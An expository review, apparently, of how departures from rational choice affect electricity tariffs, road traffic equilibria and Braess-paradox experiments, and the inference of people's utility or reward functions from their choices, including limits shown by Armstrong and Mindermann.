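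If only the first household is risk averse and p is 41, the only original equilibrium that survives is the one in which that household buys its full 7 units and the other, risk-neutral household buys none and carries all the risk. If both are risk averse, an original equilibrium survives only when p is exactly 40, and the households then buy 7 and 4 units. New equilibria may appear at other prices.

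For one value function, Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium at each price. The function is v(z) = 1 − exp(−λz), and the households must share the same a, λ and p. Each household then leaves the same gap, Δ = y_i − x_i, between its use and its purchase, and the gap satisfies

p − 2aΔ/N = F(Δ).

F(Δ) is an average of the possible later prices, weighted towards those that hurt the household most. A household that has bought too little is hurt most when the later price is high, so F rises with Δ. The left side of the equation falls as Δ rises, so the two sides can be equal at only one value of Δ.

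The formulas also show how much less these households respond to price. The table uses the paper's λ of 0.1.

| Advance price | Total gap, risk-neutral households | Total gap, exponential value function |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 41 | 4 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 40 | 1.7 |

At a price of 50, the risk-neutral pair, who use 11 units between them, would sell in advance 29 units that they don't have. Few households would make such a bet, which is a good reason to doubt risk neutrality here. But a λ of 0.1 implies extreme risk aversion. A household with a typical bill of 280 would pay 13 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 20.

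### When the tariff rises and when it falls

In the simulations, a company that buys electricity wholesale sets the price, p. One version of the company wants a high price and small gaps between purchases and use. With the exponential value function and a price cap of 50, it charged 50, the same as it would have charged risk-neutral households, for whom its best price is 53.3. In another simulation, with a different value function and a cap of 65, it charged 65, which is more than it would have charged risk-neutral households. Without a cap, the formulas give a price of about 66.7 for households with the exponential value function. Risk-averse households will pay extra to avoid an uncertain price, as they would for insurance, and the company takes advantage of this.

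The other version of the company, which maximises the households' combined expected payoff, charged the exponential households 1, the lowest price allowed. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues infer that irrationality can lower tariffs, but say they have no price for two rational households to compare this with. That price can be worked out from their formula. With two households, the squared terms cancel and the combined payoff is a constant minus 11p, so the company would also charge rational households the lowest price allowed.

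With three households of the same average size and no limits on purchases, the tariff falls from about 38 to 1. A price of 1 is below the lowest possible later price, 10, so households buy far more than they need and resell the excess at a profit. In the two-household simulation, each buys 18 extra units. The company's objective includes the households' resale profits but leaves out its own losses, so the lower tariff has little to do with efficiency, although the paper uses that word.

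### Risk aversion under another name

The theorem doesn't require the households to be irrational, although Krishnan K.S. and colleagues call them that. The households know the true probabilities, use them without distortion and choose best responses. The exponential function is a standard way to model risk aversion in expected utility theory. The paper describes such a user as "uniformly risk-averse" and uses a risk-neutral household as its rational benchmark.

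The second value function, used with the cap of 65, passes the same test. It is logarithmic for gains and linear for losses, which is unusual but still a legitimate utility function. Under it, almost any ordinary electricity bill is a loss. At a price of 40, the first household's payoff is 10 − 280 = −270, which falls in the linear part, so the household behaves as if it were risk neutral. This is why several of the original equilibria reappear in the simulation at that price. In prospect theory, the value function is convex for losses, which would push households towards gambling on the later price.

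The theorem shows that the infinite set of equilibria exists only because risk-neutral households are indifferent to fair bets. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove that a strictly convex utility function, which makes people seek risk, also removes the asymmetric equilibria, so a curved utility function is enough to fix the problem.

El Rahi and colleagues' model also fits expected utility as long as the reference point stays fixed, because it uses the true probabilities and a single kinked function of profit. It would depart from expected utility if the reference point moved while the possible profits stayed the same. Wang and colleagues' model departs from it by distorting probabilities.

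*Towards a Consumer-Centric Grid* describes a test of whether the way a bill is presented changes a household's choice. The household now pays $450 a month. One letter sets its new bill at $500 and offers a choice between a sure credit of $50 and, if it joins a new scheme, a 50% chance of a $100 credit. Another letter sets the bill at $400 and offers a choice between a sure charge of $50 and, if the household joins, a 50% chance of a $100 charge. In both letters, staying out means paying $450 and joining means an even chance of paying $400 or $500. Prospect theory predicts that most people will stay out after the first letter and join after the second, much as Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did with hypothetical money. Risk aversion can't explain this pattern, because no utility function defined on the final bill allows both choices. The paper reports no trial of these letters with electricity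 customers.

### What happened when Sacramento changed the default

There is much better evidence on a simpler change to the offer, which is to enrol households automatically and let them leave. Sacramento's electricity company tested this between 2011 and 2013 in a randomised trial, drawing on about 174,000 eligible households. It invited some to join a new tariff and enrolled others automatically. One of the new tariffs charged 75 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 p.m. on twelve days of especially high demand each summer, and slightly less than usual the rest of the time. Fowlie and colleagues report these results for that tariff.

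| | Invited to join | Enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the tariff at the start | about 20% | 96% |
| Cut in peak use on busy days, per enrolled household | 0.66 kWh an hour | 0.33 kWh an hour |
| The same cut, averaged over all households in the group | 0.13 kWh an hour | 0.31 kWh an hour |

The company had expected about half of the automatically enrolled households to leave. Over 70% of the sample would neither join nor leave by themselves. Even these households cut their peak use by 0.24 kilowatt-hours per hour, about a tenth, and their response grew in the second summer. Automatic enrolment therefore more than doubled the total reduction, although the average enrolled household reduced its use by less.

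Loss aversion could produce the same pattern of enrolment. If people treat their current tariff as the reference point, a switch that might raise or lower the bill by $10 looks unattractive, whichever tariff they start on. But then households that stood to gain more should have been keener to switch, and Fowlie and colleagues found almost no such relationship. Of the households that left the tariff in the table, 48% would have saved money on it without changing their habits. Of the invited households set to lose more than $50 over time, 21% joined anyway.

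Fowlie and colleagues conclude that inattention explains this better than switching costs or procrastination do. Inattention may even be rational here, because 96% of households would have seen their monthly bill change by less than $10. Loss aversion could still have played a part if households had no idea whether they would gain or lose, but then their ignorance would explain why the size of the gain hardly mattered.

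The trial is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' account. In their model, the price depends on how many customers take part, and customers misjudge that number. Sacramento's prices were fixed in advance, regardless of who joined. About 80% of the invited households still didn't join, so participation can be low even if customers don't misjudge what others will do.

### Which price do people respond to?

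A household also has to know what the next unit of electricity costs. Many suppliers charge more per unit as monthly use rises. Suppose the first 300 units cost 10 cents each and further units cost 30 cents each. A household that uses 400 units pays $60, an average of 15 cents per unit, but saves 30 cents for each unit it cuts. Standard theory predicts that the household will respond to the marginal price, 30 cents.

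Ito (2014), in *Do Consumers Respond to Marginal or Average Price?*, tested this in six Californian cities, each split between the same two electricity companies. Similar neighbours faced different tariffs, and the companies changed their prices at different times. The data cover 40,729 households from 1999 to 2007, with about 3.75 million monthly observations.

Households responded to the average price of electricity rather than the marginal price. When Ito included both prices in the analysis, a 10% rise in the average price cut use by about 0.5%, while the marginal price had no detectable effect. Households also didn't cluster just below the points where the marginal price jumps, even where it rose by more than 80%. Uncertainty about the month's total use doesn't explain this. A rational household that was unsure of its total would respond to the price it expected to pay for another unit,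 but that expected price predicted behaviour no better than the marginal price did.

Prospect theory does little to explain this mistake, which is about a published price and involves no gamble. Ito estimates that a 10% rise in the average price cuts use by about 0.9% over several months. At that rate, the household in the example uses about 6% too much and loses only about $2 on a $60 bill, so finding out the marginal price might not be worth the trouble.

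Ito calculated that one company's five-tier tariff, which was meant to reduce electricity use, raises total use by 0.27% compared with a flat price because people respond to the average price. If they had responded to the marginal price, use would have fallen by 2.33%. Heavy users barely notice the higher tiers, while light users see a lower price and use more.

*Misunderstanding Nonlinear Prices* finds that a few households in British Columbia make a more expensive mistake. They believe the highest rate they reach applies to everything they use, and cut back so much that they lose the equivalent of 10% of their yearly spending on electricity. Clearer bills would help them, but teaching everyone the marginal price isn't always an improvement. Ito calculates that responding to the average price wastes less overall as long as a unit of electricity costs society less than about 21 cents, because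 the upper tiers charge more than the electricity costs to supply.

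## Road traffic: how far drivers depart from the rational model

Drivers have far more practice than the households in the tariff trials. A commuter picks a route about 500 times a year and sees the result within the hour, so rational behaviour should be easier to find here than in most of the earlier cases. Most commuters don't take the fastest route, yet the rational model often predicts overall traffic fairly well. It is less reliable after the network changes, or when many drivers follow each other.

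### Two roads and the price of anarchy

Suppose everyone in a town drives to the same place by one of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The short road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes no time when empty and an hour when everyone is on it. The short road is never slower than the wide one, so rational drivers all take it and the average trip lasts an hour. Traffic engineers call this Nash equilibrium a user equilibrium.

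If a planner sent a share x of the drivers down the short road, the average trip would take

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 hours.

The average travel time is lowest when x is one half, at ¾ of an hour. Dividing the equilibrium average of one hour by this gives a price of anarchy of 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy can't exceed 4/3 in any road network if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. The limit is about 2.15 for the steeper curves that engineers often use, in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic.

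The short road fills up because each driver ignores the delay they cause. An extra driver there spends x hours on the road and adds a total of x hours to everyone else's trips. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* uses this ignored delay to explain why selfish choices lead to a worse result than a planner could achieve.

Now suppose drivers hate congestion so much that they count time on the short road double, as 2x hours instead of x. They then prefer the wide road once more than half of the town is on the short one. They split evenly and average 45 minutes, the best possible result, so the bias has the same effect as an optimal toll. The average is still 45 minutes if up to half of the drivers are rational, because those drivers all take the short road and biased drivers join them only until half of the town is on it. If 80% are rational, the average rises to about 50 minutes.

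Drivers who count the short road's time as triple its actual length average about 47 minutes. The amount of exaggeration that produces the best split depends on how sharply the road's delay grows with traffic. If delay grew with the fourth power of traffic, drivers would have to count the time as five times its actual length.

This town is also an extreme case, because one road takes no time when empty. Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, tracked commuters in Singapore and found that close to 80% used routes that, on empty roads, would take at most twice as long as the quickest one. If the town's short road took half an hour when empty and an hour when full, the equilibrium average would still be an hour, but the best plan would only reduce it to 52.5 minutes. The price of anarchy would be 8/7, or about 1.14. Benita and colleagues prove that it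 can't be higher on separate roads with delays that rise linearly with traffic, if drivers consider only routes within that factor of two. When routes can share roads, the limit is about 1.21.

### Most commuters don't take the fastest route

Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, put GPS devices in the cars of Minneapolis–St. Paul residents for up to 13 weeks. They used the same cars to measure how long each road took to drive. Only 34% of all trips and 13.5% of commutes followed the fastest route exactly. Counting routes that differed from it by up to 10% raised these figures to about 40% and 22%.

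The time lost was usually small. About half of all trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90% took less than 5 minutes longer. But the average commute in the area takes only 24 minutes, and about 30% of the commutes took at least a fifth longer than necessary. Some of these drivers may have stopped to drop off a child or buy coffee, which the GPS data couldn't always show.

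Other drivers may want something besides speed. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019) describes a survey in which people named speed as the factor they considered most. But when shown a navigation screen and asked to choose a route home, 49% picked the most fuel-efficient route and only 18% the fastest. *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* (Wang and Rakha, 2020) reports an on-road experiment in which inexperienced drivers preferred a faster but less reliable route, and became more willing to take the slower, reliable one as they gained experience. The students who learned the odds by pressing buttons instead became more willing to choose the risky option with experience when it usually paid more. A driver who has to be at work by nine can rationally give up a few minutes for a predictable trip, so these choices are evidence against the assumption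 that drivers minimise average time, but they don't show that drivers are irrational.

### Drivers who ignore small savings

Some traffic models assume that drivers switch only when they would save more than a minimum amount of time. Zhu and Levinson trace the idea to Mahmassani and Chang, who called the result a boundedly rational user equilibrium.

Suppose two identical roads, A and B, each take 20 minutes when empty and 40 when everyone uses them. Rational drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 30 minutes. Now A closes for several months, and everyone moves to B. When A reopens, drivers who ignore savings of up to 5 minutes start to move back, but they stop when 62.5% are still on B, because A is then only 5 minutes faster. The rational model is badly wrong about the traffic on each road, but it underestimates the average trip by less than 40 seconds.

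The history of the network also affects how drivers respond to a toll. Before the closure, a toll on B worth 4 minutes of a driver's time would not have made anyone switch routes. After the reopening, it would reduce B's share from 62.5% to 52.5%. Zhu and Levinson report that Lou and colleagues showed congestion charges can make traffic worse when the savings drivers ignore are large enough.

Real road closures have sometimes caused surprisingly little trouble. In 1990 *The New York Times* ran an article with the headline "What if they closed 42nd street and nobody noticed?" Major road improvements in the centre of Stuttgart reportedly brought less benefit than planners expected. Such stories are weak evidence about route choice, because drivers also change when they leave in response to changes in the network.

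### Adding a road in the laboratory

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make everyone's trip longer. Suppose 18 drivers can go from start to finish through A or through B. On the road from the start to A, each driver loses 10 points for every driver on it. On the road from A to the finish, each driver loses a fixed 210. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in reverse order. Nine drivers take each route, and everyone loses 90 + 210 = 300 points.

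Suppose a link with no travel cost is added from A to B. A driver who used to go through A can take the link and have a total travel cost of 90 + 100 = 190. The others have the same opportunity, and once all 18 take it, each driver's total is 180 + 180 = 360. No driver can do better by switching back alone, because the total on either old route would be 390.

In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) tested this network on groups of people playing for money, with 40 rounds before the change and 40 after it. With experience, the players converged on the new route, even though their earnings fell sharply. An earlier experiment with groups of 10, 20 and 40 people also strongly supported Braess's prediction, but several others found smaller effects.

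This is an easy test for the rational model because drivers don't have to predict anyone else's choice. With 18 drivers, the last road on the new route never costs more than 180, so the new route is always better than the route through A. Similarly, it is always better than the route through B.

Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, set players a harder problem. They divided 180 students into ten groups of 18 and gave them a network with four original routes and two that used new links. A new route was worth taking only if few enough others took it. Each group played 60 rounds with the new links and then 60 without them. After each round, players in half of the groups saw everyone's choices, while the rest saw only how crowded their own route was. The table gives the average cost per trip in the last ten rounds on each network.

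| | Equilibrium | Players saw all routes | Players saw only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the new links | 240 | 236 | 235 |
| Without them | 190 | 199 | 195 |

The links raised costs by 18% in one set of groups and 20% in the other, less than the predicted 26%. By then, about 16 of the 18 players in an average fully informed group were using the new routes, compared with about 15 in groups whose players saw only their own route. Over all 60 rounds with the links, the less informed players earned 11% more than the fully informed ones, because they were slower to learn the equilibrium that hurt them all.

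Without the links, the average number of players on each route was almost exactly right, but costs stayed above 190 because too many players sometimes picked the same route. Students at Tianjin University had similar difficulty. *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I* (2023) describes experiments with 312 students in groups of 16 or 24. *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (2023) reports that the traffic on each route kept going up and down over 75 to 110 rounds.

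*Network architecture and traffic flows* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2009) also found traffic close to equilibrium in a Braess experiment, but with systematic deviations. A simple model in which people learn from the payoffs of their past choices reproduced the main pattern of these deviations. The players may therefore have got close to equilibrium without calculating it.

These experiments can't show how often the paradox occurs on real roads. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) points out that experimenters set the players' goals in the laboratory, while nobody knows exactly what real drivers are trying to achieve.

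### Why individual mistakes may not change the traffic

Defenders of the rational model can argue that traffic looks as if drivers calculated equilibria, whether or not they do, because a crowded road becomes slower and the drivers who pay attention leave it. Suppose 40% of the drivers in the example with two identical roads always take A out of habit. If the rest choose the faster road, 10% of all drivers join the habitual ones on A and 50% take B, as if everyone had been rational. The prediction for each road fails only when more than half of the drivers take A out of habit. The reactions of users on a shared wireless channel protected total traffic in a similar way.

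The best evidence for this comes from about 190,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen, China, which Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018) analysed in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*. Only 28% exactly matched the fastest route in the actual traffic. But when the researchers reassigned every trip to its fastest route, the number of taxis passing through each junction changed fairly little. The reassigned trips explained 89% of the variation in taxi numbers between junctions, compared with 75% for routes that would be fastest on empty roads and 60% for routes that took account of the delay each driver causes to others.

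The 75% shows that much of the fit comes from knowing where trips start and end. The test also used travel times from the real, congested roads. A planner studying the effects of a new bridge also has to predict the congestion, and errors in that prediction could change which routes look fastest.

*Local Optimization Strategies in Urban Vehicular Mobility* supports a weaker version of the defence. Its simple model, in which drivers choose the best next step instead of planning the whole trip, reproduced most of the statistics on how long urban car trips take. So drivers may be able to produce fairly efficient traffic with much less calculation than the rational model assumes.

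### A guarantee that needs no equilibrium

Drivers who learn from experience can keep traffic within the 4/3 limit even if they never reach an equilibrium. *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) traces this argument to work by Blum and colleagues on drivers who minimise regret. Roughgarden later extended that work to many other games.

A driver's regret is their average travel time minus what they would have averaged by taking the best single route every day. Simple rules can keep regret small. In one, the driver gives each route a weight, reduces the weights of slow routes every day, and picks routes at random in proportion to the weights. With N routes, T days and times that differ by at most R minutes, this rule can keep average regret below R√(ln N / 2T), whatever the other drivers do. For ten routes, 250 days and a difference of up to an hour, this limit is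 about 4 minutes. To use the rule, the driver has to find out each day how long all ten routes took.

Suppose the time on each road is ax + b, where x is the traffic and neither a nor b is negative. Let y be the traffic on the same road under the best possible plan. Each driver has a route in that plan. If drivers have no regret, each does at least as well on average as they would have done by taking that route every day. One driver's switch hardly affects the traffic, so we can add this up over all drivers:

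average total time ≤ average of Σ y(ax + b).

The right-hand side is how long the planned routes would have taken in the traffic that actually occurred. To compare it with the best plan, we use an inequality that holds on every road:

y(ax + b) ≤ y(ay + b) + ¼x(ax + b).

The terms with a satisfy it because xy is never more than y² + ¼x², which is another way of writing (y − ½x)² ≥ 0. The terms with b satisfy it because by is never more than by + ¼bx. Adding up over the roads gives

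average total time ≤ best total time + ¼ × average total time.

Moving the last term to the left leaves ¾ of the average total time, so the average total time is at most 4/3 of the best. The proof does not require traffic to settle or anyone to predict the others correctly. If drivers have an average regret of r, the average trip time is at most 4/3 of (best average trip time + r).

This is probably the strongest defence of using rational models for commuting, but it justifies only the price-of-anarchy bound. That bound limits total travel time, so a planner can't use it to predict how many cars will use a particular bridge.

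High regret doesn't always mean bad traffic either. In the town where drivers count congestion double, those on the wide road could save half an hour a day by switching, yet the town has the lowest possible average travel time.

### Commuting students in Singapore

Monnot and colleagues measured both regret and inefficiency in Singapore, where students carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. The study used the morning trips to school of 15,875 of these students, about 57% of whom took public transport.

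The recorded trips took 1.34 times as long as Google's route planner estimated they would take on empty roads. The ratio was 1.86 for cars and 1.18 for public transport. Even the best plan couldn't make trips faster than they would be on empty roads, so these ratios are upper limits on the price of anarchy. The overall ratio is far below 2.15, the theoretical limit for fourth-power delays. At 2.15, the average trip would have taken 17 minutes longer.

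An earlier version of the study, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), also compared the car trips with the best routes in the heaviest traffic that Google reported. The recorded trips still took 1.40 times as long. Selfish but rational drivers would take the fastest route available in that traffic, so selfishness can't explain this gap. The gap may come from slow routes, stops on the way or errors in the data.

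Traffic can be bad even when the price of anarchy is low. If the town with two roads had ten times as many drivers, everyone would still spend an hour on the road at equilibrium. But the price of anarchy would fall from 1.33 to 1.03, because even the best plan would barely shorten the average trip. Monnot and colleagues therefore prefer to judge a city by comparing its trip times with those on empty roads.

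The study estimated regret by comparing each student with the fastest one who lived within about 400 metres, left within the same 20 minutes, and used the same kind of transport to the same school. Excluding the fastest students, the median difference was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean was close to 6 minutes, on trips averaging 29 minutes. If everyone had a regret of 6 minutes, the best plan might average as little as 15.75 minutes, and the guaranteed limit on the ratio of actual to best average travel time would rise from 1.33 to 1.84.

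But random delays could explain differences of this size without anyone making a mistake. If two students take equally good routes and their travel times vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the slower student will be behind by a median of 4 minutes 46 seconds and an average of 5 minutes 38 seconds.

About 94% of students who always used the same kind of transport also took the same route every day. Monnot and colleagues see this as a sign that traffic has settled. They also found that in 113 of 230 groups, the same student was fastest on every day they could compare. That is weaker evidence, because it would happen by chance half the time in a group of two students with two recorded days. Students who repeat a route may have found the best one or may never have tried another, and many of them were passengers who had no say in the route.

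### Rare events and changed roads

Regret is an average over many days, so it barely reflects rare events. A driver who loses an hour in a snowstorm adds only 14 seconds to their average regret over 250 working days. Drivers with almost no average regret could still choose very badly in an evacuation, when the choice of road matters most.

A change to the network also makes some of drivers' experience obsolete. The students in Gisches and Rapoport's experiment were still moving towards equilibrium after dozens of rounds, and 60 rounds would be 12 weeks of driving to work. Real-time information could speed up learning, but it also changes how drivers behave. *Exploring the Braess Paradox* simulates drivers who choose routes based on current conditions and finds that they deviate from the standard predictions, especially in heavy congestion.

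More information can even make trips slower. In a two-route laboratory experiment reported in *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014), telling people about travel conditions before they chose a route raised their costs. Noussair and Qiao found in a later experiment, *Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2026), that giving everyone congestion information reduced efficiency at first but improved it in the long run, as people adjusted. An authority that evaluated a new information service after a few weeks might therefore cancel one that would have worked.

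### When drivers follow the crowd

The as-if defence relies on attentive drivers leaving crowded roads, whereas drivers who follow the crowd join them. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which some people are rational and the rest, the herd, choose the most popular option even if another would be better for them. If there are n options and the herd is less than 1/n of the population, the equilibria are the same as if everyone were rational. With two routes, the herd must include at least half of the drivers to change the equilibria, but with ten routes a tenth may be enough.

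They apply the model to a Braess network. Each of the two original routes has one congested road and a fixed cost of 1. A free link lets drivers use both congested roads and avoid the fixed cost. The table shows the average cost when a congested road costs 0.7 times the share of drivers on it.

| | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone rational | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| 80% herding, herd takes the new route | 1.48 | 1.40 |
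| 80% herding, herd takes an old route | 1.48 | 1.53 |

When everyone is rational, the link makes traffic slightly worse, as Braess predicted. When most drivers follow the herd, the link helps if the herd takes the new route and hurts if it stays on an old one. Vyas and colleagues conclude that, in networks where the paradox occurs for rational drivers, adding a link generally helps only if few drivers are rational and someone can steer the herd. Even then, the link undoes only some of the harm from herding, since the travel cost of 1.40 is still higher than the 1.35 that rational drivers would face without the link.

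The model uses no data from real drivers, and its herding drivers never learn from experience. Without the link, their travel time is 1.56 every day, while the rational drivers' is 1.14 on a nearly empty road. Commuters would probably notice such a difference within a few weeks. Herding seems more likely in an evacuation or in the first days after a closure, when drivers know little about the alternatives and can see where everyone else is going.

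Traffic might never settle if the population is more varied. *Multi-type random game dynamics* (Vyas, Das and colleagues, 2026) models people who choose in turn, after seeing what earlier people chose. Some are rational, while others follow the crowd or avoid it. In the model, the share of people choosing each option always settles when there are two options, but can cycle indefinitely when there are three or more. The worked example is a concert queue, though the paper also mentions drivers who choose a route after seeing the congestion.

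Navigation apps could produce something like a herd by sending all their users down the same road, but they could also spread them out. Suppose 30% of the drivers in the town with two roads use an app that always sends them down the wide road. The average trip falls from 60 minutes to about 47, but the app's users still take 60 minutes while everyone else takes 42, so they have good reason to delete the app. If everyone used the app, it could send half of them down each road and swap the halves daily, so that they all averaged 45 minutes. But a driver who ignored the advice on wide-road days would get to work in 30 minutes every day.

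## Learning a person's utility function from choices

A navigation app could suggest better routes if it had a measure of how much each driver minds an unpredictable trip. Few people can state such preferences as numbers, so engineers try to infer them from choices. A robot may record how someone drives and search for the utility function that best explains the driving. Roboticists call the utility function a reward function and the method inverse reinforcement learning. Companies that train language models show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and fit a function that gives the preferred answers higher scores. They then train the model to write answers that score highly.

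A designer who predicts choices badly may set a useless price, while inferring the wrong utility function may lead the designer to build a system that optimizes for something the person doesn't want.

### What the choices determine

Most of these systems assume quantal response, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls it the most popular model of random choice in this field. With two options, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals the precision λ times the utility gap between them. If a person chooses A 73% of the time, the odds are 2.7 to 1, and λ times the gap is 1. The choices determine only this product, so the gap could be 1 with a precision of 1, or 0.5 with a precision of 2.

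This is often harmless. If the same person chooses A over C 88% of the time, that product is 2, so the utility gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B, whatever the precision. A system that serves one person needs only these ratios.

Comparing people is harder. Suppose Ana cares a lot but chooses carelessly (a utility gap of 2 and a precision of 0.5), while Ben cares little but chooses carefully (a gap of 0.5 and a precision of 2). Both pick A 73% of the time. Fitting both with the same precision will produce equal estimated gaps, although Ana's true gap is four times as large as Ben's.

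Pooling many people's answers adds another ambiguity. If 73% of raters choose answer A over answer B, every rater may lean slightly towards A, or 73% may firmly prefer A and the other 27% firmly prefer B. In the second case nobody made an error, but a single quantal response model fitted to all the raters treats the minority's answers as noise.

### Fitting a model and testing it

Suppose a designer wants to know how much phone owners need to be paid to lend out their processors. The designer first chooses a form for the model. In this example, an owner offered m cents accepts with log odds λ(m − c), where c is what lending costs the owner in cents.

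The designer then collects choices. Owners accept 27 of 100 offers at 6 cents and 73 of 100 offers at 10 cents. The likelihood of any pair of values for λ and c is the probability that the model gives to exactly these 200 answers. Fitting the model means finding the pair with the highest likelihood, which is λ = 0.5 and c = 8. Doubling λ to 1 would make the answers almost 20 million times less likely. (The data can determine λ here only because the designer has assumed that each cent adds one unit of utility.)

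The last step is to test the model on choices that weren't used to fit it. The model, fitted to offers at 6 and 10 cents, predicts that owners will accept 95% of offers at 14 cents. If they accept only 80%, the assumed form of the utility function is wrong, perhaps because some owners refuse at any price. More offers at 6 and 10 cents would not have revealed this, so it is better to hold back all the answers at certain prices, or from certain groups of people, than a random sample of answers.

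Maghsudi and Davy point out that researchers can estimate a behavioural model's parameters from data on similar people in similar games, without data from the game they want to predict. That would help the designer of a new service, but it isn't always clear which games are similar enough. For example, in the patrol experiments, the weight that attackers put on the chance of meeting a guard grew by more than half when the game had more targets.

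With enough data, flexible models can predict choices better than the classic theories. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and found that neural networks could improve on expected utility and prospect theory. In 2025, Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues found that a neural network also beat the leading theories for simple two-player games, using more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games. But a designer with only a few hundred choices will probably do better with a formula that has two or three parameters.

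### Why choices alone can't reveal what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even perfect predictions would not be enough to learn a person's utility function. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner". The planner includes all the person's biases and turns the reward function into actions, which are all an observer sees.

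Suppose Ana refuses 10 cents to lend out her phone. She may value the battery more than the money and choose well, she may want the money but always pick the option she likes less, or she may have no preferences and refuse by reflex. Each explanation predicts the refusal and can be extended to everything else she does. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. Without further assumptions, a system that acts on an inferred reward function could therefore do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

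More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the system can predict everything the person will do. Not knowing the precision leaves the ranking of the options intact, but this problem is much worse because the system could get the ranking backwards.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The second explanation of Ana's refusal differs from the first only by two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner, so the two are almost equally simple. The third may be simpler than either, because it only has to describe what Ana does. A sensible explanation must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about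 minus signs for reasonable programming languages. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, and support this with informal arguments.

People do guess each other's preferences every day, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Some of these are easy to supply. For example, few people would object to assuming that Ana doesn't always choose what she likes least.

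Other assumptions are more controversial. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A system that has to decide whether the popular answers are mistakes therefore has no common view to adopt.

### Adding assumptions and known goals

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how much a few extra assumptions help. The study simulated twelve kinds of people walking across a grid to collect rewards. Some were rational, while others were shortsighted, easily tempted, or over- or underconfident about where a step would take them. Half also made random errors.

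Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how each kind of person turned rewards into actions, assuming that a person plans the same way on similar grids. That assumption isn't enough, since someone who always seeks the lowest reward also plans consistently, so they added a different second assumption in each of two versions. In one, they gave the network the true rewards on 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. In the other, they gave it none, but first trained it to imitate a rational person and then adjusted it to the data.

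The table shows how much reward a system could collect by planning with the rewards it had inferred, as a share of the maximum and averaged over the twelve kinds of people.

| Assumption about the person | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Rational and free of errors | 67% |
| Quantal response | 80% |
| Unknown bias, some rewards known | 90% |
| Unknown bias, close to rational | 86% |
| Unknown bias, no other assumption | 3% |

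Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect the result in the last row. Yet the network in that row predicted behaviour best. For the rational person, it correctly predicted 72% of actions on new grids, against about 63% for the network that started out close to rational. A designer who compared the two only on unseen choices would have picked the network whose inferred rewards were almost useless.

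The neural network also lowered the share for the rational person, which rose from about 87% to 98% when Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation of how a rational person plans. With this calculation, the share was still between 87% and 99% for the biased people who made no random errors, even though the calculation ignored their biases. But it fell to 9% for someone whose only fault was making random errors. So in these grids, assuming that people never make random errors lowered the share far more than ignoring a systematic bias did.

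### What a wrong model of the person costs

Biases can matter much more when a system has to explain behaviour in detail. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long tasks take. A system that instead attributes the missed deadline to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

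*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that even a tiny bias can make the inferred rewards arbitrarily wrong if it takes the worst possible form. Under the quantal response formula, a small change in behaviour can have a large effect on the inferred utility gap between two options. With a precision of 1, the gap is 6.9 for someone who picks the better option 99.9% of the time and 9.2 for someone who picks it 99.99% of the time. The same change of 0.09 percentage points starting from 73% would alter the gap by only 0.005.

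Hong and Bhatia also identify conditions under which the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They consider these conditions reasonable, and their tests with simulated and human data support the theory. If the conditions hold, improving models of people is worthwhile even if they never become perfect.

A system can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who couldn't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages. A robot that doesn't account for this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot interprets the person's choice as the worst possible feedback for their true goals and updates towards the opposite goals.

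The electricity trial in Sacramento shows how easily this could happen. About 20% of the invited households were on the new tariff, compared with 96% of those enrolled automatically. A system that treated each household's tariff as a deliberate choice would infer, at a precision of 1, that the invited households disliked the new tariff by 1.4 units of utility and that the automatically enrolled households liked it by 3.2. But the two groups were similar, and most households had not made a choice.

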